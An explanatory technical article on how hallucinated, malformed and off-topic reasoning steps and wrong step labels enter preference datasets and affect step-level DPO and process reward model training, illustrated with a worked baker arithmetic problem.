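# Hallucinated, malformed and off-topic reasoning steps in preference data, and their effect on step-level training

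## Steps, step labels and preference pairs

Language models solve mathematics problems by writing out a solution step by step, and one wrong step is often enough to make the answer wrong. Step-level training gives the model feedback on individual steps, not only on the whole solution. The trainer either supplies a judgment of each step or shows the model two possible next steps and marks one as better. A language model writes most of the steps, and people, other models or automatic checks judge them. A step may contain an invented fact, a formula that breaks off halfway or the start of an unrelated question, and a judgment may be wrong. How much damage each fault does depends on how training uses the steps.

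### From a solution to a preference pair

Take this problem: a baker makes 3 trays of 12 rolls, sells 20 rolls and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does the baker fill? The answer is 4. Suppose a model writes:

1. Three trays of 12 make 3 × 12 = 36 rolls.
2. After selling 20, the baker has 36 − 20 = 26 rolls left.
3. 26 ÷ 4 = 6.5, so the baker fills 6 bags.

Step 2 is the first wrong step. Step 3 is harder to judge, because the division is right but the 26 is wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) discuss a similar case in *ProcessBench*. They conclude that correctness becomes debatable after the first error, so they mark only that error.

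A step is a segment of a written solution that training treats as a unit. Conventions for where a step ends vary, and a badly placed break can turn good text into a malformed step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) trained its model to put each step on its own line. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) prompted its model to number the steps. Zheng and colleagues found that splitting at blank lines cut some solutions into fragments and left others as long paragraphs, so they had a language model divide the text again.

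A preference pair is two candidate next steps that follow the same beginning, one preferred and one rejected. In the baker example, the beginning is the problem plus step 1. The rejected step is the line ending in 26, and the preferred step is "After selling 20, the baker has 36 − 20 = 16 rolls left."

Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 such pairs. They sampled solutions from the model, kept those with a wrong final answer, and had a person or GPT-4 find the first wrong step. The model then generated new continuations from the steps before it. If a continuation reached the right answer, its first step became the preferred one. They note that a continuation can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so steps chosen this way may need another check. In other datasets, the preferred step is a gold step, meaning one taken from a reference solution and assumed to be correct.

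The argument for training on steps is that most wrong solutions start with correct ones. Rejecting the baker's whole solution would also train the model against step 1, which is correct. Lai and colleagues compared the two approaches on 5,000 training pairs. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% before this training, 55.0% after whole-answer training and 55.8% after step-level training. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%, in the same order. The test set has 5,000 problems, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 0.8-point gap between the two methods on the smaller model is therefore weak evidence, but the 1.6-point gap on the larger model is more convincing.

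### How likely a step is

Many methods for choosing or filtering steps rely on the probability a language model assigns to them. The model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Before each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly with length. If every token has probability 0.9, a step of 10 tokens has probability 0.35 and a step of 50 tokens has probability 0.005, although neither contains an unlikely token. The usual remedy is the average log-probability, which is the mean of the logarithms of the token probabilities and equals −0.105 for both steps. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text. Perplexity is the exponential of minus this average, so higher values mean less predictable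 text. A perplexity of 37 corresponds to a choice among 37 equally likely tokens at each point.

Here are three candidates for the core of the baker's second step, each five tokens long, with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Candidate | Token probabilities | Probability of the step | Average log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 − 20 = 16 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 0.9 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
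| 36 − 20 = 26 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.98, 0.05 | 0.034 | −0.68 | 2.0 |
| 36 − ) } = | 0.8, 0.9, 0.001, 0.01, 0.002 | 0.000000014 | −3.61 | 37 |

For the correct step, the five natural logarithms are −0.22, −0.11, −0.05, −0.02 and −0.11. Their sum is −0.51 and their mean is −0.10.

The wrong step differs from the right one in a single token, and averaging over the step's tokens reduces the effect of that difference. In a 20-token step, the same mistake would move the average by only about 0.14. Broken text contains many surprising tokens, so it stands out far more than an arithmetic mistake does.

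Probability also depends on how familiar the wording and style are, so it doesn't measure truth. A false statement can be quite likely and a correct step unlikely. Lai and colleagues report that steps corrected by GPT-4 had much lower log-probability under the model in training than the model's own steps.

### The step-level DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model directly on preference pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model, then trains the language model to produce high-reward answers while staying close to the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation that makes the separate reward model unnecessary. For the best model under that objective, an answer's reward equals a constant times the logarithm of how many times more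 likely the answer is than under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This second term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

Step-level DPO applies the same formula to two steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

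Here $x$ is the problem, $s_{<k}$ the correct steps so far, $s_w$ the preferred step and $s_l$ the rejected one. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction divides a step's probability under the model in training by its probability under the reference model, so the logarithm is zero when the probability hasn't changed. The constant β sets how strongly a given change counts, and so how far the model moves from the reference. Lai and colleagues used 0.5 for their 72-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the others.

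The difference between the two terms is the margin. The sigmoid function σ maps the margin to a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the preferred step beats the rejected one. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over the dataset.

Before training, both fractions equal 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct step from 0.60 to 0.75 and cuts that of the wrong step to a fifth of its original value. With β at 0.4, the margin becomes 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.39.

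No term in the formula depends on whether a step is true, so swapping the labels would train the model to prefer 36 − 20 = 26. The loss also sums the log-probabilities of a step's tokens instead of averaging them, so a long step can move the margin more than a short one.

Variants of Step-DPO change which steps are used in training and where the step labels come from. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) replaces the original loss, which optimizes only the first incorrect step, with one that uses a reward for every step. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps Step-DPO as a comparison method but takes the step labels from an automatic scorer instead of a person or GPT-4.

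### Process reward models

A process reward model (PRM) reads a problem and a partial solution and scores each step. Trainers use PRMs to pick the best of many sampled solutions, to supply rewards in reinforcement learning and to label steps for preference pairs.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the common form of the training loss, a cross-entropy summed over steps. For one solution with $K$ labelled steps it reads:

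$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\right]$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, and $r_i$ is the probability of correctness that the PRM outputs at the end of step $i$. Only one of the two terms is nonzero at each step. If the PRM gives the baker's first step 0.95, the penalty is 0.05. If it gives the incorrect second step 0.30, the penalty is 0.36, but if it gives that step 0.90, the penalty is 2.3.

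Suppose the PRM rightly gives the second step a 0.02 probability of being correct, but the dataset labels that step correct. The penalty is 3.9, the largest so far. A wrong label produces the largest penalty when the PRM is both accurate and confident, and training then pushes the PRM toward the error.

Lightman and colleagues trained only up to the first incorrect step, so the baker's third step would contribute nothing. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities. Selecting the highest-scoring of many sampled solutions with their best PRM gave a right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems.

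Step labels mean different things in different datasets. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish correctness labels from value labels. A correctness label records whether the step is sound in itself. A value label records how likely the step is to lead to the right final answer, and usually comes from rollouts, which are completions sampled from that step onward. A sound step can therefore have a low value label if the model seldom reaches the right answer from it. Whether a label is wrong depends on which of the two it was meant to record.

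### PRM800K and ProcessBench

Research in this field often uses two datasets with human step labels, one mainly for training and one for testing. PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. Labellers rated each step positive, neutral (correct but making no progress) or negative. In the main phase, they stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step.

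OpenAI's page for the dataset shows one full solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The third step factors 200,000 incorrectly and is labeled −1. The page also shows four alternatives to that step, three labeled 0 and one labeled −1. Because they all follow the same earlier steps, a step labeled 0 and a step labeled −1 can be used as a preference pair.

PRM800K is not a random sample of model output, because Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored well under their current PRM. Only 14.2% of the solutions end correctly. Labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions, so those who passed could still make mistakes, though they were also checked during the work. The instructions put gibberish, off-topic text and steps that are hard to verify in the same lowest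 category as false statements, so a negative label could stand for any of these.

ProcessBench is a test set of 3,400 solutions written by twelve models. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school level), MATH (harder), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (Olympiad level). Experts with doctoral-level training marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, counting from 0, or entered −1 if they found no error. The baker's solution would get the label 1.

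The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A model that locates the error in 40% of the flawed solutions and marks 90% of the correct ones as correct scores 55, while a model that marks every solution as correct scores 0.

To produce these labels, Zheng and colleagues had three experts judge each solution, and added up to two more if the three disagreed. The first three agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three experts agreed. They accept that some wrong labels probably remain, especially on Olympiad problems.

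They also found that 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% for GSM8K. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps are correct on hard problems.

Zheng and colleagues list typical errors of mathematics, logic, concepts and completeness, but not broken syntax or off-topic text. A good ProcessBench score is therefore evidence that a model can find flawed mathematics, but only weak evidence that it can handle malformed or off-topic steps.

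### Bad text and wrong verdicts

An entry in a step dataset can be faulty in its text or in its label. Text noise is a step whose text is hallucinated, malformed or off-topic. Label noise is a wrong verdict on a step, whatever the quality of its text. A plain slip such as 36 − 20 = 26, correctly labelled "rejected", is neither kind of noise, and the method needs such examples. Slips and hallucinations can be hard to tell apart, but a hallucinated step typically introduces something the problem does not contain, such as burnt rolls.

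| Second step | Label | Fault | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 − 20 = 16 rolls are left. | preferred | none | raises a correct step |
| 36 − 20 = 26 rolls are left. | rejected | none | lowers a realistic mistake |
| 36 − 20 = 16 rolls are left. | rejected | label noise | lowers a correct step |
| Six rolls burned, so 10 are left. | rejected | text noise | lowers an invention; legitimate data |
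| Six rolls burned, so 10 are left. | preferred | text and label noise | rewards an invention |
| 36 − ) } = | rejected | text noise | legitimate, but teaches little and can distort scores |
| The answer is 4 bags. Next question: a train leaves at noon. | preferred | text and label noise | rewards leaving the problem |

A hallucinated step labeled "rejected" is valid training data, because the model should write fewer such steps. Bad text does harm in three situations. The most obvious is when a wrong verdict makes it the preferred step. This could happen in the train example, where the text contains the right answer, so a check of only the final answer could pass it.

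Pairs containing bad text can also take the place of more useful pairs in a dataset. By the probabilities given earlier, the model would write 36 − 20 = 26 about once in 30 attempts and the broken string about once in 70 million, so a pair that teaches it to avoid the broken string corrects almost nothing.

Finally, an extreme probability can distort a score or an update. A rule that picks the candidate with the lowest model probability will choose the broken string (−3.61) over the real mistake (−0.68). If training makes the broken string a hundred times less likely and leaves the preferred step's probability unchanged, the DPO loss with β = 0.4 drops from 0.69 to 0.15. This is a larger drop than in the useful example above, even though the model is no better at subtraction.

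Wrong labels and gibberish steps need different remedies. Most of the methods that the DPO survey by Liu and colleagues groups under data noise target wrong labels. Even if every label were corrected, gibberish that was correctly rejected would stay in the data. A filter that removed all gibberish would still keep the pair that rejects the correct step 36 − 20 = 16.

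## How hallucinated, malformed and off-topic steps get into the data

In step datasets, preferred steps come from reference solutions or from sampled solutions with the right final answer. Rejected steps come from failed attempts, weaker models, deliberately spoiled solutions or the losing branches of a search. How many hallucinated, malformed or off-topic steps get in depends largely on whether anyone checks the steps themselves or only the final answer.

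### Reference solutions written or divided by a model

A gold step counts as correct because it comes from a reference solution, but a language model often wrote that solution. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on about 81,000 solutions from GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that can run code. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer. This kind of filter misses any hallucination that doesn't change the answer.

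Lu and colleagues also checked 87 solutions with correct answers from their own fine-tuned model and found errors in 2 of 369 steps, about 0.5%. With so few errors, the true rate could be close to 2%. The problems came from GSM8K and MATH, so the figure is weak evidence about Olympiad problems, where Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in about half of the solutions with correct answers.

A model that divides a solution into steps can also alter it by rewording a line or dropping a condition. Dataset builders can catch this by joining the steps and comparing them with the original. Summaries are harder to check. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) trains on two levels, a short plan for each step and the detailed working, and compact summaries replace the earlier working when it trains on plans. If a summary gave 26 rolls where the working had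 16, the mistake would be in the shared beginning of the pair, so both candidates would start from the wrong number.

### How Step-DPO builds its pairs

Step-DPO takes its preferred steps from the model being trained instead of from a reference solution. Lai and colleagues use the first wrong step of a failed solution as the rejected step, and the first step of a new continuation that reaches the right answer as the preferred step. People and GPT-4 only locate errors and rank answers, which is less work than writing corrections. Having a person or GPT-4 judge the rejected step to be wrong also gives some protection against label noise.

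The preferred step is less protected against errors. Suppose a new continuation of the baker's solution begins "After selling 20, the baker has 36 − 20 = 18 rolls left" and then says "18 ÷ 4 = 4.5, so the baker fills 4 bags." The final answer is right, so the first line becomes the preferred step, even though 36 − 20 is 16. Lai and colleagues suggest that a person or GPT-4 filter out such cases.

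Lai and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 should write the corrections. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on steps that GPT-4 had corrected raised its MATH score from 54.8% to 55.1%, while training on the model's own steps raised it to 55.8%. The 0.7-point gap is about one standard error of a single score, so it is weak evidence that the model's own steps work better. They extend the conclusion to human-written steps, but GPT-4 wrote all the outside corrections in this experiment.

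Their explanation is that the model assigns outside text a low probability, which is hard to raise through training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a similar gap between human and model writing. It scored wrong steps by their likelihood under an 8-billion-parameter model, with higher scores meaning more likely. Students' wrong steps averaged 0.11 and those of language models 0.33. Two models from other families gave the same ordering on a perplexity measure. The comparison covers only wrong steps, but it shows that a step's probability depends heavily on who wrote it. In a dataset with human gold steps and model-written rejected steps, the two groups therefore differ in authorship as well as quality.

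Training also changes which outputs the model is likely to produce, so a fixed set of pairs gradually stops resembling them. *Structured Multi-Level Modeling* therefore samples new pairs from the current model in each round of training. These pairs reflect the model's current tendencies, including any bad ones it has picked up.

### Rejected steps that nobody checked

Finding the first error requires human time or calls to a strong model, a dependence that *Full-Step-DPO* criticizes in earlier methods. A less demanding method uses the gold step as the preferred step and a single step sampled from the model as the rejected one, on the assumption that the sample is worse.

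The assumption fails whenever the model can already do the step. By the probabilities given earlier, the model writes 36 − 20 = 16 about 60% of the time, so about 60 of every 100 unchecked rejected steps at this point would be correct and therefore mislabeled. Removing exact copies of the gold step would help, but correct steps worded differently would remain. Harder problems reduce this label noise because the model gets the step wrong more often.

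Checking each step separately avoids having to assume that a rejected step is bad. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a checker that passes or fails every action of an agent operating web pages, and records the reason. In one example, the agent set a priority field to Low when the goal specified High. The pipeline looks for two attempts at the same goal that reached the same page and then diverged, and it pairs the action that passed with the one that failed. The checker can still be wrong about either action.

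Dataset builders also use weaker models when a strong one makes too few mistakes. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *PSPO*, collected human labels on reasoning steps and found that GPT-3.5 wrote mostly good ones, so they added steps from other models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Abel, to get more negative examples. But a weak model's errors may differ from those of the model being trained. If its formatting also differs, training can lower the rejected step's probability by penalizing the formatting, without teaching the model anything about the mathematics.

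### Making a model go wrong from a chosen step

Step-Controlled DPO produces errors on purpose and controls where they can begin. Lu and colleagues start from a solution with a correct final answer and no sign of a failed or corrected step. They choose an intermediate step at random, keep everything up to that point and let the model write the rest at a higher temperature. They repeat this until a continuation ends in a wrong answer. They then label the correct ending as preferred and the wrong ending as rejected.

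Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, the model samples each token with a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power $1/T$:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them. In the baker example, the right answer, 16, is 18 times as likely as the realistic mistake, 26, at temperature 1. At temperature 1.4, it is only about 8 times as likely, so the mistake gains a factor of 2.3 relative to the right answer. Earlier in the same step, 20 is 950 times as likely as a stray closing bracket at temperature 1 and about 134 times as likely at 1.4, so the bracket gains a factor of 7. Raising the temperature boosts nonsense more than plausible mistakes, and the vocabulary contains far more nonsensical continuations than plausible ones.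 Each stray token then becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token.

Lu and colleagues found that when they raised the temperature at once and held it high, the model could produce garbled strings, which they describe as containing no reasoning mistake and no valuable information. They therefore start at 1.1 and add 0.05 with each new step, reaching the maximum of 1.4 at the seventh. They report that this made garbled text less frequent, but they do not say how much remained. The final check does not filter out garbled solutions, because they are unlikely to end in the right answer and so qualify as rejected examples.

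The method can also reject correct steps. Suppose the hot continuation begins with the correct step 36 − 20 = 16, followed by the incorrect step 16 ÷ 4 = 5. Both steps are part of the rejected ending. If the correct step is worded identically in the chosen and rejected endings, its contributions to the DPO margin cancel. If the wording differs, training lowers the probability of the correct step as worded in the rejected ending.

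Lu and colleagues mixed these pairs with ordinary pairs of whole solutions and compared the result with DPO on a similar number of ordinary pairs only. They fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models, all built on Mistral-7B:

| Starting model | MATH before preference training | Ordinary DPO, similar amount of data | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own, trained on code and prose | 43.2% | 45.7% | 47.7% |
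| MetaMath | 28.2% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| MathCoder | 39.3% | 41.1% | 43.3% |

The gain over ordinary DPO is about 2 points on two models and 0.3 on the third. For MathCoder, ordinary DPO with less data scored 42.9%, so the method beats the better baseline by only 0.4 points. These results modestly support the method, but they don't show how much the garbled remainder hurts training, because no experiment compares training with and without it. Lu and colleagues add that the method is not very effective on solutions written purely in code.

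### Branches of a search tree

A tree search generates several next steps from the same beginning, continues from each and estimates which branches lead to good results. Two steps from the same beginning can then form a preference pair. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues label step preferences automatically with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a branch's value from repeated exploration. Liu and colleagues' survey of reward models describes a related method, MCTS-DPO, which uses the model's evaluation of its own work to pair high-value steps with low-value ones.

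Garbled sibling steps usually end up on the rejected side, because continuations from them seldom succeed, so they tend to receive low values. Hallucinated siblings are more likely to end up on the preferred side, because a false statement may not affect the final answer, and a model that evaluates its own steps may accept a claim it made up. A sound step can also receive a low value if its continuations happen to fail, as when a valid move in a formal proof leads to a dead end.

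Many siblings are also near-duplicates, differing in a word or in the order of the terms in a sum. *TPO* (2024) learns from a ranked list of the responses in a tree instead of from separate preference pairs. It compares steps two at a time and adjusts each step's reward according to how similar they are, which gives more influence to pairs whose steps differ. This could also give more influence to pairs with a garbled sibling, since gibberish differs from a good step more than a realistic mistake does.

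A divergence in the text doesn't identify the cause of a failure. Liu and colleagues also describe CausalFlow, a method for agents that changes individual steps to find the one that caused a failed run, then pairs that step with a validated correction. This requires additional runs, but it directly tests whether the step caused the failure.

### Facts the model knows but gets wrong

Some hallucinated steps occur because the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and others contradict facts it knows. For example, a model might correctly answer that February 2024 had 29 days when asked directly, but use 28 in the middle of a long calculation about delivery dates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, call this kind of error a context-sensitive factual hallucination.

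One study tested two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 2,500 questions. A much larger Qwen3 model checked each final answer. When the answer was wrong, the larger model located the faulty step and classified it as either conflicting with its context or stating a false fact. It then rewrote each false fact as a separate question for the small model. The study attributed the original error to missing knowledge if the small model got this question wrong, and to the reasoning context if it answered correctly.

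Hu and colleagues report that context-sensitive errors made up nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases. For the standard instruction-following version, the breakdown of all 2,500 answers was:

| Judge | Correct | Context conflict | Missing knowledge | Context-sensitive | Context-sensitive share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 66.32% | 7.12% | 3.80% | 22.76% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.40% | 10.20% | 4.40% | 21.00% | 59% |

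The category is the largest under both judges, but its share depends on the judge. The procedure sorts every wrong answer into one of the three hallucination types, so an arithmetic slip counts as a hallucination. It leaves out false steps in solutions that end correctly, which are the ones most likely to become preferred steps. A model might also answer the separate question correctly because the rewriting made it easier. The 70% figure is therefore a share of wrong answers from small models, not the rate of hallucinated steps in a preference dataset.

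A second experiment supports the idea that surrounding text causes errors. Hu and colleagues had a model add irrelevant conditions to problems while keeping the answers unchanged. The instruction-following version's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on GSM8K and from 78.0% to 71.2% on MATH, while the reasoning version's fell by 13.3 and 6.0 points. If the rewriting changed some answers, these drops overstate the effect. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also cites evidence that models often fail to use knowledge they have.

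This affects how to repair the data. Resampling from just before the error, as Step-DPO does, has a good chance of producing the correct step if the model has learned the fact. Otherwise, resampling may produce no correct step, or may reach the right answer only by chance.

Hu and colleagues use the same property in training. They sample eight solutions to a question and have the model judge whether each step agrees with the other solutions or contradicts them. Steps that agree get more credit, and solutions with correct answers count for more in the comparison. After this training, context-sensitive errors fell from 22.76% to 16.90% of all answers, while context conflicts rose slightly, from 7.12% to 7.68%. These figures compare the trained model only with the untrained one, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for part of the fall. Checking for agreement also can't expose a false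 claim that the model repeats in every sample.

### Broken code, unfinished proofs and bad splits

Malformed steps arise during sampling, as in Step-Controlled DPO, or when software splits up sound text. In solutions that include code, one missing character can make a step malformed. For example, `print(36 - 20` contains the right calculation but doesn't run because it lacks a closing parenthesis. In Step-Controlled DPO, Lu and colleagues screen preferred solutions for strings such as "error" and "apologies", which appear when code fails or the model corrects itself. They don't describe a similar screen for rejected solutions, so code that failed to run can remain in them.

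Formal proofs have stricter syntax. In Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, a step with an unclosed bracket fails before the software checks any mathematics. A step that cites a nonexistent theorem can have perfect syntax and still fail, but it counts as hallucinated, not malformed. A dataset that records only "failed" doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

Splitting reasoning into steps can damage both formats. For example, a proof command that divides an argument into two cases often spans several lines. A rule that ends a step at every line break separates the command from its cases, and the resulting fragments fail on their own even though the whole proof is valid.

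Some methods cut inside sentences on purpose. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization* (2025) starts a new step wherever the model's confidence in a token falls below a threshold. If that happens at the result, the baker's second line is split into "After selling 20, the baker has 36 − 20 =" and "16 rolls left." The second piece continues the first normally, so a preference pair that shares the first piece can still be useful. But the second piece looks malformed to a judge that reads it alone. Its first token is also improbable by design, so a score based on average log-probability would partly measure where the cut fell.

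Truncation produces the same kind of fragment at the end of a text. Generation stops at a token limit even if the model is halfway through a formula, and training software also has limits. Lu and colleagues used a limit of 1,024 tokens for preference training on two of their 7-billion-parameter models, and Li and colleagues' reward model accepts at most 256. Longer examples must be dropped or cut short. A solution that stops at "16 ÷ 4 =" contains no mistake, but an automatic check that finds no final answer may count it as wrong, and the correct steps before the cut can then become rejected steps.

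### Text that leaves the problem

A model keeps writing until it produces an end token or reaches the length limit. If it has learned from worksheets and textbooks, where one exercise follows another, it may write another exercise after an answer. A solution to the baker problem might end with "The baker fills 4 bags. Exercise 8: a tailor cuts 30 metres of cloth into 5 equal pieces." The model might also stay closer to the subject and ramble about what the baker could do with larger bags.

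The effect on the label depends on how the checker finds the answer. A checker that takes the first stated answer extracts 4 and accepts the whole text, including the exercise about the tailor. If the model goes on to solve that exercise, a checker that takes the last answer extracts 6 metres and rejects a correct solution. Step-DPO limits the damage by keeping only the first step of each continuation, but when that step is also the last numbered one, it can still include the extra exercise. Methods that train on whole endings, such as Step-Controlled DPO, don't cut the text after the first step.

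Text can also drift off the subject in the middle of a solution. Li and colleagues have a labelling rule for this. Labellers mark a step positive if it is correct and helps to reach the answer, and neutral if it is correct but doesn't help. They mark it negative if it contains an error or is irrelevant to the question. For the baker problem, the rule would give:

| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| After selling 20, the baker has 16 rolls left. | positive |
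| A bag of 4 rolls holds more than a bag of 3. | neutral |
| After selling 20, the baker has 26 rolls left. | negative |
| Rye flour absorbs more water than wheat flour. | negative |

The statement about flour is true but gets the same label as the subtraction error. Li and colleagues list about 20,700 positive, 3,400 neutral and 10,100 negative labels across six datasets of questions about quantities, but they don't divide the negative ones into errors and irrelevant text, so we can't tell from these counts how common off-topic steps are. The mix also wouldn't reflect ordinary model output, because they added weaker models to obtain more negative steps. To balance the training set, they repeated neutral and negative steps two or three times, which gives any mislabelled step among them extra weight.

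The distinction between neutral and negative steps also matters less in training than one might expect from the labels. The reward model learns all three categories, but a step's reward is only its probability of being positive. An idle remark about bags and a stray fact about flour can therefore both receive a reward near zero, even if one is labeled neutral and the other negative.

Li and colleagues also make the reward depend on the number of steps. They take the geometric mean of the step scores, so that a long solution doesn't score lower merely because it multiplies more probabilities, and then apply a factor that peaks at about four steps. With their settings, a four-step solution keeps its full score and a twelve-step one keeps about 39%. The length factor discourages rambling, but it penalizes a twelve-step argument just as much when every step is necessary, and it doesn't penalize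 a four-step solution that contains an irrelevant line.

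## Labelling steps by sampling completions

Paying people to judge every step is expensive, so builders of large datasets often label steps using rollouts, which are sampled completions of a partial solution. This method needs only a problem, a partial solution and the known final answer. A language model, called the completer, writes the rollouts, and a program checks their final answers. The resulting Monte Carlo label is a value label, meaning that it measures whether the completer can still reach the correct answer from that step. Trainers usually treat it as a label of whether the step itself is correct, which causes much of the noise.

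### Hard and soft labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined two versions of the label. To label the baker's second step, the completer receives the problem and the first two steps and writes K rollouts. The soft label is the share of rollouts that end in 4 bags. The hard label is 1 if any rollout ends in 4 bags and 0 if none does:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*] \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\,\mathbb{1}[a_k = a^*]$$

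Here $a_k$ is the final answer of rollout $k$, $a^*$ is the reference answer, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If each rollout independently succeeds with probability $p$, the hard label is positive with probability $1-(1-p)^K$.

Suppose the second step is 36 − 20 = 26, and the completer notices the slip and recovers in 10% of its rollouts. With K = 8, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.9⁸ = 0.43, so the wrong step gets the label "correct" 57% of the time. Now take a sound step in an Olympiad problem so hard that the completer finishes it in only 10% of its attempts. The possible labels and their probabilities are the same for both steps:

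| Successful rollouts out of 8 | Probability | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | incorrect |
| 1 | 38% | 0.125 | correct |
| 2 | 15% | 0.25 | correct |
| 3 or more | 4% | 0.375 or more | correct |

No rule that uses only the number of successes can tell these two steps apart, even with more rollouts. With 64 rollouts, both soft labels settle near 0.1 and both hard labels are positive 99.9% of the time.

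More rollouts can make hard labels less accurate. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer agreed with the manual labels 86% of the time at four rollouts. Agreement fell as they added rollouts, which they attribute to false positives. This fits the formula, which gives a wrong step with a 10% recovery rate a 34% chance of a positive label at four rollouts and an 81% chance at sixteen. The sample is small, though, and covers only grade-school problems.

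A stricter threshold mislabels fewer wrong steps but more sound ones. Requiring two successes out of eight would cut the wrong step's chance of a positive label from 57% to 19%, but the sound step's chance would fall by as much. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. In a separate comparison, hard and soft labels both gave an average ProcessBench F1 of 40.2. Zhang and colleagues think heavy noise hid the difference, because hard labels did better than soft ones after the team kept only solutions where a judge model and the rollouts agreed on the error's location.

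Monte Carlo labels are also poor at detecting irrelevant or malformed steps. A remark about rye flour doesn't change the baker's numbers, so the completer will probably succeed about as often as before, and the irrelevant step gets a positive label. A capable completer may also ignore a broken string such as 36 − ) } = and redo the subtraction. If it does this in half of its rollouts, the hard label is positive 99.6% of the time. If a weaker completer can't recover from the string, the same step gets a negative label, so the label on a malformed step depends heavily on which model writes the rollouts.

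### Rollouts whose answer a program cannot read

A rollout counts as a success only if the checking program can find its answer and match it to the reference. Suppose 40% of the rollouts that would have succeeded break off mid-formula or ramble until the length limit. A sound step with a 30% success rate then appears to have an 18% rate, and its chance of a false negative with K = 8 rises from 6% to 20%. For a sound step at 10%, the chance rises from 43% to 61%. A step at 90% is hardly affected, so the extra false negatives fall mainly on hard problems.

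Ordinary checker errors have a smaller effect if they occur at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. Rejecting 14% of correct answers at random would raise the false-negative rate for the sound step with a 10% success rate only from 43% to 49%.

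But these errors may not be random. If the completer always writes the answer to a problem in a notation that the checker can't match, all eight rollouts fail and every step in the solution looks wrong. *TinyV* (2025) used language models to re-examine responses that a widely used checker had rejected, and found that the checker had rejected correct responses to 42.1% of the 95,000 problems, mostly because of language, formatting or notation. Every response in this analysis had its final answer in the expected box, so the figure doesn't include responses that were cut off before the answer.

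Reinforcement learning has a similar problem with truncated text. *DAPO* (2025) notes that penalizing solutions cut off at the length limit can punish sound reasoning for being long, and reports that leaving these solutions out of the loss made training more stable. A dataset builder could likewise replace truncated rollouts with new ones. However, confused reasoning may ramble more than clear reasoning, and replacing truncated rollouts would then make wrong steps look better than they are.

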